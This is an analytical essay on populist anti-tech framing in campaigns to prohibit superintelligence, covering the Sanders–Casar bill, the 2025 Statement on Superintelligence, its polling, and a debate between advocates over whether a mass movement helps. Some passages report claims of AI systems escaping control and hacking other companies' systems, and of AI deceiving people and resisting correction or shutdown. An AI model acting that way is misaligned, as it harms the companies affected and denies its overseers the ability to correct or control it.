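# Populist anti-tech framing in campaigns to prohibit superintelligence

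## What does it mean to argue for a ban in populist terms?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and since 2025 a growing number of scientists, campaigners and politicians have asked governments to prohibit its development, either permanently or until developers meet stated conditions. Some argue that the technology is dangerous. Others use populist anti-tech framing, arguing that a few technology billionaires are forcing AI on everyone else and that ordinary people should stop them. Often the same people make both arguments. Defenders of the populist framing believe that it can put pressure on governments from outside. Its critics, many of whom want the same ban, fear that it will drive away the officials and technologists whose help a working ban would need.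 Most of the campaigns, and most of the evidence about them, are American.

### What a ban would cover, and why people want one

Reporters usually place superintelligence a step beyond artificial general intelligence, which would equal human reasoning. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) is an example. Legislators have set a lower threshold. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency sets safety rules. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the term to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and to any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders,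 Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, used "surpass" instead of "match or exceed".

The bill would also outlaw any system with at least one of six "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to automate AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the libertarian writer Del Schlangen noted that the bill's sponsors had credited current models with that capacity. By the sponsors' own description, then, the bill would ban products that people already use.

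The White House uses "super intelligence" in a further sense, as a new name for artificial intelligence. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Days later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some agencies still use the old name. A federal "super intelligence" programme may therefore concern ordinary chatbots.

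The case for prohibition starts with the risk of losing control. Developers do not fully understand their systems, and a system much more capable than its overseers might resist correction, so one mistake could be permanent and could end in human extinction. Sanders's office pointed to cases in 2026 in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. Advocates also worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI and leaves people less time to notice problems. According to Reason, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Even Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained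 recursive self-improvement, according to Giella. Opponents of a ban usually reply that somebody else would build superintelligence first.

### Two accounts of populism

People mostly apply the label "populist" to their opponents, and hardly anyone claims it. In *Populism* (2017), the political scientists Cas Mudde and Cristóbal Rovira Kaltwasser try to define the term without relying on disapproval. They describe populism as a "thin-centered ideology", a small set of ideas that needs a larger ideology, such as socialism or nationalism, to produce a programme. Those ideas are that the people are pure and united, that the elite is corrupt and equally united, and that politics should express the people's general will.

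Populists distinguish the people from the elite on moral grounds, so wealth or office alone does not settle who belongs to the elite. Austria's Freedom Party used to attack "the media" while treating one friendly tabloid as a true voice of the people. Similarly, a campaign against AI companies can count a famous AI researcher as an ally. Populists may also use "the people" to mean the citizens as rightful rulers, the common people, or the nation, and they draw the line by political power, social and economic standing, or nationality, respectively.

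Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser argue that a definition of populism is useful only if it excludes something. Theirs excludes elitism, which keeps the moral division between the people and the elite but casts the people as the danger. It also excludes pluralism, the view that society consists of many overlapping groups whose interests politics should reconcile through compromise. The exclusion of pluralism matters for a ban because someone would have to negotiate it.

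In *Populism: What's in a Name?* (2005), the Argentine theorist Ernesto Laclau defined populism as the linking of unmet demands into a chain against a named enemy, whatever the demands are. He started from demands because he thought the search for populist beliefs was hopeless. Suppose the residents of a neighbourhood ask city hall for a bus route to the area where most of them work. If city hall agrees, the matter ends without anyone questioning its right to decide. If it refuses, the residents are annoyed but little else changes. But if it has also failed their neighbours on water, housing, schools and security, people who want different things now share an opponent, and their requests become what Laclau called fighting demands.

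As one demand comes to represent a longer chain of others, the link between the slogan and its original content weakens. People angry about layoffs, surveillance and the data centre next door could all rally behind "ban superintelligence", but legislators would then learn less and less about superintelligence from the slogan. Such a chain does not always form. Laclau attributed the failure of American farmers' populism in the 1890s partly to the difficulty of uniting black and white farmers and to distrust between farmers and urban workers.

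The same text can fit one account better than the other. In the September press release, Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs", and Sanders said that the American people, with people throughout the world, "must determine that future". The release describes an elite at fault, a people, and a popular will that should prevail, so it fits Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser's definition well. It fits Laclau's less well, because nearly every complaint in it concerns companies losing control of dangerous systems, and little in it connects that complaint to wages, rents or health care.

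### How a frame works

Sociologists use the word "frame" for an interpretation of events that activists use to win supporters, gain the sympathy of bystanders and discourage opponents. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of the research, describes three tasks of framing. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and assigns blame for it. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a plan for achieving it. Motivational framing gives the listener a reason to join in.

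Some of the research that Benford and Snow reviewed suggests that the diagnosis of a problem limits which remedies look reasonable. Someone who blames a handful of executives will see the point of a law against their companies more readily than the point of a treaty with China. Blame can also split people who agree about the danger. In the 1980s, groups campaigning for nuclear disarmament fought bitterly over whether the main cause of the threat was moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both superpowers. Most of these could also be blamed for the danger from AI today.

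Naming a culprit does not guarantee that people will be angry at it. In one survey, Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but were angry at their own government or at politics in general.

Benford's study of the American disarmament movement found that activists gave four kinds of reason to act: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and action was a duty. The more they stressed severity and urgency, the less they believed they could achieve anything, so they appealed to duty to compensate. Campaigners who warn that AI may kill everyone within a few years face the same problem. One practical attraction of the populist version may be that a human opponent, with a company and shareholders, makes the fight look more winnable than "the technology" does.

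### "AI populism" is wider than a campaign for a ban

In April 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun defined "AI populism" in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". Others have since adopted or disputed her definition. In this worldview, out-of-touch billionaires build the technology and push it onto an unwilling public for ends such as layoffs and surveillance. People who see AI this way care little whether ChatGPT is useful or driverless taxis are safer.

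Sun's definition covers much that has nothing to do with superintelligence. It includes opposition to AI in general, whereas Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI systems and praised medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. Her examples include residents who block data centres, artists who hunt for AI use among their peers and, at the extreme, violent attacks on executives. She also includes organised interests such as unions, environmentalists and social conservatives, which were all rushing to produce AI plans by the spring of 2026. She thinks AI had become a justification for policies that people already wanted. For Sanders, she says, it is a new reason for single-payer health care or a tax on billionaires.

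The definition is also narrower in one respect, because a researcher who uses AI every day and fears only much later systems can support a prohibition without being an AI populist.

Sun drew on incidents in the news and her own meetings in Washington, not on a survey of what people believe. In a passage quoted in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026), the technology critic Brian Merchant objects that most people are not forming a new worldview about a billionaires' project. He argues that they see AI as an extension of an already unequal economy, and that "AI populism" is really just populism. If Merchant is right, a ban on superintelligence would address only a small part of the anger that campaigners hope to draw on. The same essay contrasts American hostility with a more cheerful mood in China, which it attributes to greater trust in elites there. It offers no figures,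 but the contrast is a reason not to assume that an American argument would work elsewhere.

### One demand in three versions

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) repeats this demand. The three wordings below, invented for comparison, each call for a prohibition.

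> **Expert warning.** Nobody knows how to control an AI system more capable than its makers. Governments should ban building one until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, and they should act now because a warning is no use once the system exists.

> **National security.** No country could be sure it could control a superintelligent system, no matter who built it. The United States should ban such systems at home and negotiate an agreement with China that inspectors can verify, because the nation's survival depends on it.

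> **People against billionaires.** A few of the richest men on earth are building machines to replace you, and nobody voted for it. They have the money, but we have the votes to make Congress shut them down until the public decides otherwise.

| | Expert warning | National security | People against billionaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blame** | Ignorance of how to control the technology | Rivalry between states | Self-serving company owners |
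| **Remedy** | A halt while research continues | A domestic ban and a verified treaty | A ban aimed at the companies |
| **Who decides** | Scientists and regulators | Presidents, diplomats and security agencies | Voters, through Congress |
| **What would end the ban** | Scientific agreement on safety | A change in what rivals are doing | Public consent |

The original demand contains two conditions, scientific agreement and public consent. The expert version keeps the first and the populist version keeps the second, while the security version depends on how a foreign government behaves. If researchers announced a sound method of control, supporters who joined because of the expert warning would have what they asked for, but those who joined to oppose the billionaires might well refuse consent because the same men would still own the result.

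The security argument for a ban is the easiest to turn into an argument against one. Trump also starts from competition between states, but he concludes that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported. To argue from that competition to a ban, an advocate has to persuade officials that the winner would not control the superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, but he did not endorse the Sanders and Casar ban.

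Campaign texts seldom keep to one version of the argument. The Sanders press release warns about oligarchs, but also about AI-designed viruses and company leaders who admit that they do not understand their own products. Its remedies are more technocratic than its opening suggests: a cabinet-level agency, a board of scientific advisers and international agreements, alongside prison terms of up to 20 years. A campaign can evidently combine a populist diagnosis with a remedy that relies on experts.

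### Outside pressure and inside strategy

Advocates can influence officials from outside, through voters, protest, the media and elections, or from inside, through expert advice, private meetings and negotiation. Outside pressure makes it politically riskier for officials to do nothing. Laclau's residents were following an inside strategy when they asked city hall for a bus route, because they accepted that the officials had the right to decide.

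In February 2026, Sun sat in closed-door meetings in Washington where representatives of opposing political camps described campaigns they were about to launch. She concluded that one side had money and the other had public support. By late March, she found, policymakers who had seemed paralysed were rushing to develop an AI agenda. Her account is one observer's impression, and it doesn't show how much of this change came from public anger rather than other events that month.

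Outside pressure can be organized. *Artificial Debates* (2026) predicts that some opportunistic political force will build a professional movement on anti-AI feeling, and that its message will be "ban it" because a radical slogan spreads more easily than a careful proposal. The paper compares this to immigration, where "build a wall" won more support than managed policy.

The route and the framing are separate choices, although campaigners often make them together. Scientists can give a sober warning on television, and a lobbyist can tell a senator in private that voters loathe technology billionaires. Casar has varied his approach. He put his name to the bill against "AI oligarchs", and two months later, according to Reason, he suggested that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone might win Republican votes.

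A campaign can also be popular without being populist, because populism depends on how the speaker divides society, not on how many people agree. If nine in ten voters backed a ban because they feared an accident that would kill everyone, executives included, the campaign would have majority support without blaming a corrupt elite. Sanders made this kind of argument when he introduced the bill and cited scientists' warnings of an existential threat to humanity. A speech against oligarchs, however, is populist even if it persuades nobody. A poll that finds majority support for prohibition therefore cannot, by itself, show that populist framing produced that support.

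## What did the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence ask for, and was it populist?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI and other technologies, published a 30-word call for a prohibition on superintelligence. In March 2023 the institute had published a letter asking AI developers for a six-month pause. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* reports that no major company agreed, and that the letter's best-known signatory, Elon Musk, was founding an AI company at the time. Two months after that letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and a group of AI scientists declared in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority".

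### The text, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* grants in its preamble that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". It objects more narrowly to the stated goal of many leading companies to build AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That is a higher threshold than "match or exceed" in the later Sanders and Casar bill. It is also higher than the threshold in the institute's launch press release, now on its website under a 2026 date. In that release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) wrote of AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks.

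The preamble lists economic obsolescence, lost liberties, national security and extinction as concerns, without ranking them. A signatory need share only one. The organisers said they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge requires people to know that others agree with them. A senator who privately worries about superintelligence may keep quiet until she sees an admiral and a Nobel laureate express the same worry publicly.

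The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" but names no government, treaty or penalty. It also leaves "development" undefined, so the word could cover anything from early research to the final training run. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence, which, read broadly, would include much of what AI companies do today. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the prohibition to rule out only steps with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence. A law based on his reading would barely affect the companies as long as superintelligence remained several years away.

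The prohibition would remain until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The text doesn't specify which scientists count, how many of them must agree, whether those employed by AI companies get a say, or who would declare that a consensus exists. The words "will be" also require scientists to agree on a prediction that whoever builds superintelligence will do so safely, which is harder than agreeing that somebody could build it safely.

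The other condition, "strong public buy-in", is even looser. It might mean a run of good polls or a vote in a legislature, in the United States or everywhere. The organisers gave no threshold for "strong" and did not say what should happen if the public consented and later changed its mind. Because both conditions must hold, either scientists or the public alone could keep the prohibition in force. The phrase "not lifted before" also does not commit anyone to lifting the prohibition once both conditions are met.

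Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, signed but denied that he was asking for a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called the text a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that, by its developers' own account, has a significant chance of causing human extinction. On his reading, the developer would bear the burden of proof, as the maker of a new medicine does. His reading describes the statement's scientific condition well but leaves out its public one. The institute did call it a ban, heading its October newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

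### Who signed and who refused

The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The best-known signatories fall roughly into six categories.

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| **AI scientists** | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao |
| **Former officials** | Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland |
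| **Religious figures** | Paolo Benanti, an adviser to the Pope on AI; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim |
| **Conservative media** | Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Glenn Beck |
| **Business founders** | Steve Wozniak of Apple; Richard Branson of Virgin |
| **Royals and entertainers** | Prince Harry and Meghan; Stephen Fry; Joseph Gordon-Levitt; will.i.am |

They signed for different reasons, some of which Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who is president of the institute, described in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a recorded debate from November 2025. He said Mullen saw losing control of a superintelligence as a threat to national security, whether the government fell to a foreign power or to a machine. He said Bannon, like Bernie Sanders, feared that workers would come to depend on handouts. Religious leaders, by his account, spoke of human dignity, and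 some asked why they should help atheists build a new god. CBS News described the choice of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to reach Trump's political movement while Trump's staff were trying to loosen limits on AI.

Signature counts on launch day varied with the hour. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* gave the lowest, Fortune (2025) had more than 1,000, and The Daily Beast had more than 2,000. By the end of the month the Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000. Its website has since shown 134,015, so nearly half arrived in the first ten days or so. When the count stood at 71,390, it included 5,000 added in bulk from Ekō, a campaign group that ran a copy of the petition. Anyone can sign, so the total shows how far the campaign reached among sympathisers but little about everyone else.

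No head of a leading American AI company signed the statement. Tegmark told reporters that he had written to all of them but had not expected them to sign because, in his view, they felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going". The institute listed researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories, along with a few executives of smaller firms, such as Emad Mostaque. According to Tegmark, another employee of a top company wanted to sign but feared for his career. One OpenAI employee who refused to sign doubted that signing would harm anyone's career there. The employee objected that the text was too vague to turn into good law and was likely to push development into secrecy.

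A milder request later won much more support inside the AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The request probably won more support largely because it did not call for a prohibition, although nine months of further AI progress may also have changed some minds.

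The White House was hostile to the statement. Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter, according to thezvi. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had dismissed the idea of existential risk shortly before the statement appeared, and that David Sacks, who led AI policy, had accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering" a week before it. The article disclosed that Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute.

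### The poll behind the 64% and the 5%

The institute released a poll with the statement as evidence that buy-in was missing. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description added that many researchers expect such systems to follow human-level ones quickly, perhaps within weeks, and that proponents promise enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Few people had thought about the subject in such detail before, so their answers partly reflect this description.

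When the pollsters asked how development of superhuman AI should proceed, 30% chose never, and 34% chose only after confirmation that developers could control the AI and make it safe. The institute publicised the combined figure of 64%. The pollsters classed another 16% as ambiguous, and 16% as "bought in" because they favoured development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

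The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the 5% in its highlights as supporters of the status quo of "fast, unregulated development", but explains further down the page that they are the share who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Tegmark then announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% includes the undecided, the ambiguous and roughly 11% who would let companies carry on through normal business processes. Many of that 11% would presumably be content with the status quo too.

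The 64% figure is more reliable, but it doesn't measure support for the statement. Neither of the answers it counts mentioned scientific consensus or public consent, and someone could want confirmation of safety without wanting a law. A separate question, about an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, also drew 64%. The finding that most Americans want strong regulation is firmer, because 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and only 12% opposed strong regulation.

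The breakdown also suggests how the buy-in condition might work. If scientists reached a consensus and everyone who had asked for confirmation accepted it, half of American adults would be bought in, including those who already are. Another 30% would still oppose superintelligence on any terms. It is unclear from the organisers' text whether that would count as strong buy-in.

### Objections to the wording

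The fullest criticism came from Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before joining the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. His main objection was that nobody can show a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of one, so a ban that ends when scientists agree on safety needs an exempt institution where they can do the work. Governments, which already have armies and police, would presumably run it. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes his conclusion that this would be "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

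Ball added that he would have kept quiet about a demand never to build superintelligence. He was troubled by the promise to lift the ban once scientists had proof of safety. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had assumed the organisers included the condition to win over people like Ball. The exchange appears in the post by thezvi, who also rejected Ball's premise that the only alternative to a race is a global monopoly.

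Ball's other complaint was that legislators would have to define superintelligence, and would probably do it badly. In the debate with Tegmark, he imagined an AI that had solved the open problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences and reasoned about law better than any person. He expected such a system by about 2030. He thought it need not be dangerous, yet a ban would outlaw it under many plausible definitions.

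Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence. Regulators could list the harms that society will not accept and make each company show that its system stays within limits, as the builder of a nuclear reactor must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Ball doubted the comparison because aviation regulators check particular things, such as the chemistry of an engine's turbines, and a general-purpose AI has no comparable list of parts. He also thought that a regulator with such broad powers would attract everyone with a grievance against AI. He would not worry if the Supreme Court voted on whether a new model was likely to take over the world. But if a panel of unions and other interests were asked whether the model would be good for the economy, he thought the panel might well block a useful product because it threatened jobs. He suspected that many of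 the signatories had concerns of that vaguer kind. Tegmark agreed that their motives differed widely.

Tegmark defended the statement's vagueness as "not a bug, but a feature". The organisers wanted to build political will first and leave the drafting to legislators. He pointed out that people had agreed child pornography should be banned before experts settled who counts as a child. The argument is reasonable for a petition, but the analogy is weaker than it looks. Most people could recognise clear cases of that crime before any law defined its limits, whereas AI researchers do not agree on which systems, if any, are on the way to superintelligence.

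Tegmark and Ball estimated the risk so differently that better wording would not have settled the matter. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence above 90% if governments impose no safety standards, while Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills much of humanity at about 0.01%. A clumsy law that holds back medicine or science is the larger danger if Ball is right, but if Tegmark is right, hardly any side effect of a ban could outweigh its benefits.

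### Popular consent and expert authority

The statement falls well short of populism as Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser define it. It describes AI companies only as having a "stated goal", without accusing them of greed or bad faith, and it identifies their opponents as "experts and public figures". The buy-in condition does invoke the popular will, but it gives both the public and scientists a veto, so the public can't decide alone.

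Even the requirement for public buy-in was too populist for some. One person who had signed the 2023 extinction statement would happily have signed this one if it had contained only the scientific condition, but decades of living in California had left them distrustful of direct democracy as a way to make critical decisions. This critic accepted that buy-in need not mean a referendum, although a referendum seems the most obvious way to find out whether people want something. The statement's defenders did not always insist on public buy-in either. Russell left it out of his summary, and Tegmark outlined to Ball a system of safety standards in which independent experts would make the decision.

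The statement could still be populist despite its rich and famous signatories, since populists can count a friendly billionaire such as Branson among the people. But those names make the list a poor way to show ordinary people's anger. Tegmark made the more modest claim that the argument, once "the nerds versus the nerds", had gone mainstream.

The organisers were more willing to set the public against the companies in their publicity. Engadget reported that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had told NBC News that AI companies, their founders and "the economic system that's driving them" had chosen this path for everyone. In the press release he complained that developers had never asked humanity whether it approved. "We did," he said, referring to the institute's survey of 2,000 Americans, "and they think it's unacceptable." In the same release he also judged the companies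 by what the public wants, what scientists think is safe and what religious leaders feel is right, so he appealed to expert and moral authority as well as popular opinion.

Tegmark's own language was only partly populist. He told Ball that "a small fringe group from Silicon Valley" wanted to build something like an alien species, against the wishes of nearly everyone else. Yet he also told reporters that he felt for the chief executives, whom he saw as stuck in a race to the bottom. He said he wanted to "stigmatize the race" until the US government stepped in, whereas a thorough populist would have stigmatised the executives themselves.

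The poll results do not fit a simple story of people against experts, because respondents ranked international scientific organisations and national regulators highest when asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. Technology companies came fourth. Only those who knew least about current AI put the companies first. They were also less hostile to superhuman AI, with 49% "not bought in", compared with 72% of the best informed. However, the quiz that sorted respondents gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown, so it may have selected for worry as well as knowledge. Some 65% of respondents thought that the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, and 66% thought the same of possible human extinction, so the survey gave campaigners no reason to think that either argument would be more persuasive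 than the other.

The institute has since put more emphasis on the complaint about power. Its October newsletter carried a call to rein in "Big Tech's unchecked power". In March 2026 it launched a broader set of principles, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, set the launch amid "a rising backlash to Silicon Valley overreach". But the email announcing the 2025 statement to its mailing list had already urged supporters to "take our future back from Big Tech". One person who had signed the day before thought that this "brand of populism" might put off undecided employees of the big technology companies.

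## Why do some advocates expect the framing to work, and others expect it to backfire?

The signatory who disliked this "brand of populism" was joining an existing argument. Seven weeks before the statement appeared, on 3 September 2025, Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* urged AI safety advocates, who work to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, not to organise a popular movement. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay from April 2026, argues the opposite, largely through two campaigners, Alex McCoy and John Sherman.

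Both sides argue more about mass movements than about slogans. Their arguments also apply to populist framing, because both expect a mass movement on AI to draw on anger at technology companies.

### The case for a popular campaign

McCoy is building a left-wing coalition at Humans First, a political advocacy group. Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, spent decades in television and video production. Their argument, with Transformer's additions, has four premises.

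| Premise | What would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** AI companies can outspend safety advocates, who therefore need another source of power. | Industry money defeats safety bills that have expert backing but no organised following. | Such bills pass anyway, or safety donors match the industry. |
| **2.** Private persuasion has failed. | Officials accept the experts' case in private and still do nothing. | Expert advice alone produces binding limits on the most advanced AI. |
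| **3.** Politicians follow organised voters. | Legislators change their votes after a campaign, and no other event explains it. | Legislators change what they say but not how they vote. |
| **4.** Most voters care more about jobs, children and power than about extinction. | Messages about those concerns bring more people to meetings, protests and polling stations. | People agree with the messages but do no more than before, or warnings of extinction work equally well. |

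The AI industry has much more money than safety advocates. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. McCoy thinks safety advocates can never match the industry's power through persuasion alone, so they need allies who have power of their own. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who use quantitative reasoning to try to do the most good), similarly argues that, with trillions of dollars invested, only a powerful outside force will make the companies change direction.

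In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht argues that AI safety advocates can bargain without a mass following because they have generous donors and strong institutions in Washington. He denies that they are poor charities fighting a rich industry. But he also counts among their strengths the expectation that voters will soon care much more about AI, so his argument relies partly on the public pressure he advises them not to create.

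Whether private persuasion has failed depends on what counts as success. Transformer describes years of closed-door meetings between researchers, executives and policymakers, who kept quiet partly for fear of starting a race, which started anyway. In a 2024 survey about the field's mistakes, 17 prominent AI safety experts complained most about overly theoretical arguments and insularity. One of them, Daniel Filan, asked what people would think if climate campaigners had founded the three biggest oil companies. The same year, California's governor vetoed a fairly moderate safety bill that leading AI companies had opposed.

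Leicht would count transparency rules, whistleblower protections and outside audits as progress. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls such measures clearly inadequate, because if an audit showed that a system was too dangerous to build, somebody would still have to stop it. A new audit law would therefore persuade Leicht, but not most supporters of a ban, that the inside strategy works.

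McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats a populist movement as inevitable, leaving open only whether reformers will use it. As a historical example, it credits the Civil Rights Act to a conservative president responding to a movement. The movement did put pressure on Lyndon Johnson, who signed the act in 1964, but he was a Democrat with a liberal programme.

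Leicht accepts that public attention can move politicians, but he thinks it helps mainly to block things. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, opponents ranged from Nashville musicians to people who fear human extinction from AI, and they did not need to agree about anything else. Writing a new law requires precision, and he expects politicians to be less precise when voters give an issue higher priority. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) similarly predicts that public pressure will make AI policy in Britain more reactive. A ban on superintelligence does not fit neatly into Leicht's distinction, because it would block something but also require officials to write definitions and negotiate inspections.

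Some supporters of a ban doubt popular pressure for other reasons. A reader of Transformer objected that a purely left-wing movement would not sway a right-wing administration. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a veteran campaigner for economic equality and lower emissions writes that the public and experts oppose corporations and government on AI, as they do on climate change. From experience, the campaigner expects this struggle to be slow at best, and there may be little time.

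The claim about voters' priorities is based on a 2025 Seismic poll, reported by Transformer, in which extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Sherman imagines a family in Ohio. The father dislikes the new AI rules at work, a data centre is going up behind the local school, one child confides in ChatGPT, and another wants to leave college for a construction job. Sherman would start with those worries and raise extinction later. McCoy sees no conflict between the two, since people who have such worries now may also believe in Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films.

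The Future of Life Institute's poll complicates this premise, because extinction and concentrated power did about equally well as reasons not to build superhuman AI. People may rank extinction last and still find it a good reason. Neither poll shows what would move people to take political action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tests this with experiments on whether political arguments about AI and jobs change people's willingness to take part in politics as well as their opinions.

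Even if all four premises hold, it follows only that a broad coalition would have more power than safety advocates have alone, and it might use that power for something else. Sherman calls jobs and data centres "side roads" to his goal, but Leicht doubts that most people who join over those issues will ever come to support it.

### The case against building one

Leicht wrote his 2025 essay shortly before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known believers in extinction risk, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He makes four claims, any of which could be true without the others.

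| Premise | What would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| **5.** Useful policy demands will keep changing, and a mass movement cannot keep up. | Campaigns defend rules that experts have dropped, or split when leaders revise them. | Members accept revised demands and stay. |
| **6.** Stronger grievances will take the movement over. | Negotiators give up limits on superintelligence to keep provisions on jobs or electricity bills. | Those limits survive the bargaining. |
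| **7.** Officials discount support that donors helped to organise. | Officials dismiss voters' calls once they learn who paid for the campaign. | They respond to the calls anyway. |
| **8.** Officials and the public will blame experts for what protesters do. | Expert groups lose meetings or funding after a protest goes wrong. | Officials tell the groups apart, or find the experts more reasonable by comparison. |

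Leicht supports the first of these claims by pointing to the speed of technical change. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have an unworkable demand today. So would one formed around a limit of 10^25 computing operations for training a model, because developers now make much of their progress in other ways. Road-safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people died. The public can't measure the risk of extinction in the same way, so a movement's members may see a change of policy as a betrayal.

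Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with many different complaints behind one demand but could not unite them behind another. The UK Independence Party did badly after the referendum. The example is weaker now because Nigel Farage, the party's former leader, has since won many of the same voters for Reform UK by campaigning on immigration and on the failure of elites to deliver Brexit. A populist movement can evidently change its demands, though policy experts may not get to choose the new ones. Leicht also wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as leaving the EU, and seven weeks later the Statement on Superintelligence supplied one. Changes in training methods do not make the demand for a ban on superintelligence outdated, though they might do so to a law enforcing the ban.

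The claim about stronger grievances describes what researchers call goal drift, a movement's shift from its founding demand to others that attract more support. Leicht expects hostility to corporations, environmental worries and anger at inequality to attract more people than the fear of extinction does, and to supply the movement's demands whenever leaders cannot explain what members should ask for. In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), he applied this argument to a bill to halt data-centre construction that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a few days earlier. He argued that labour and environmental interests would win the trade-offs because they have bigger lobbies, and that legislators facing an election would pass the domestic halt and leave an international treaty for later. Computing power and talent would then move abroad, which he thinks would leave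 people who fear catastrophe worse off than if nothing had passed.

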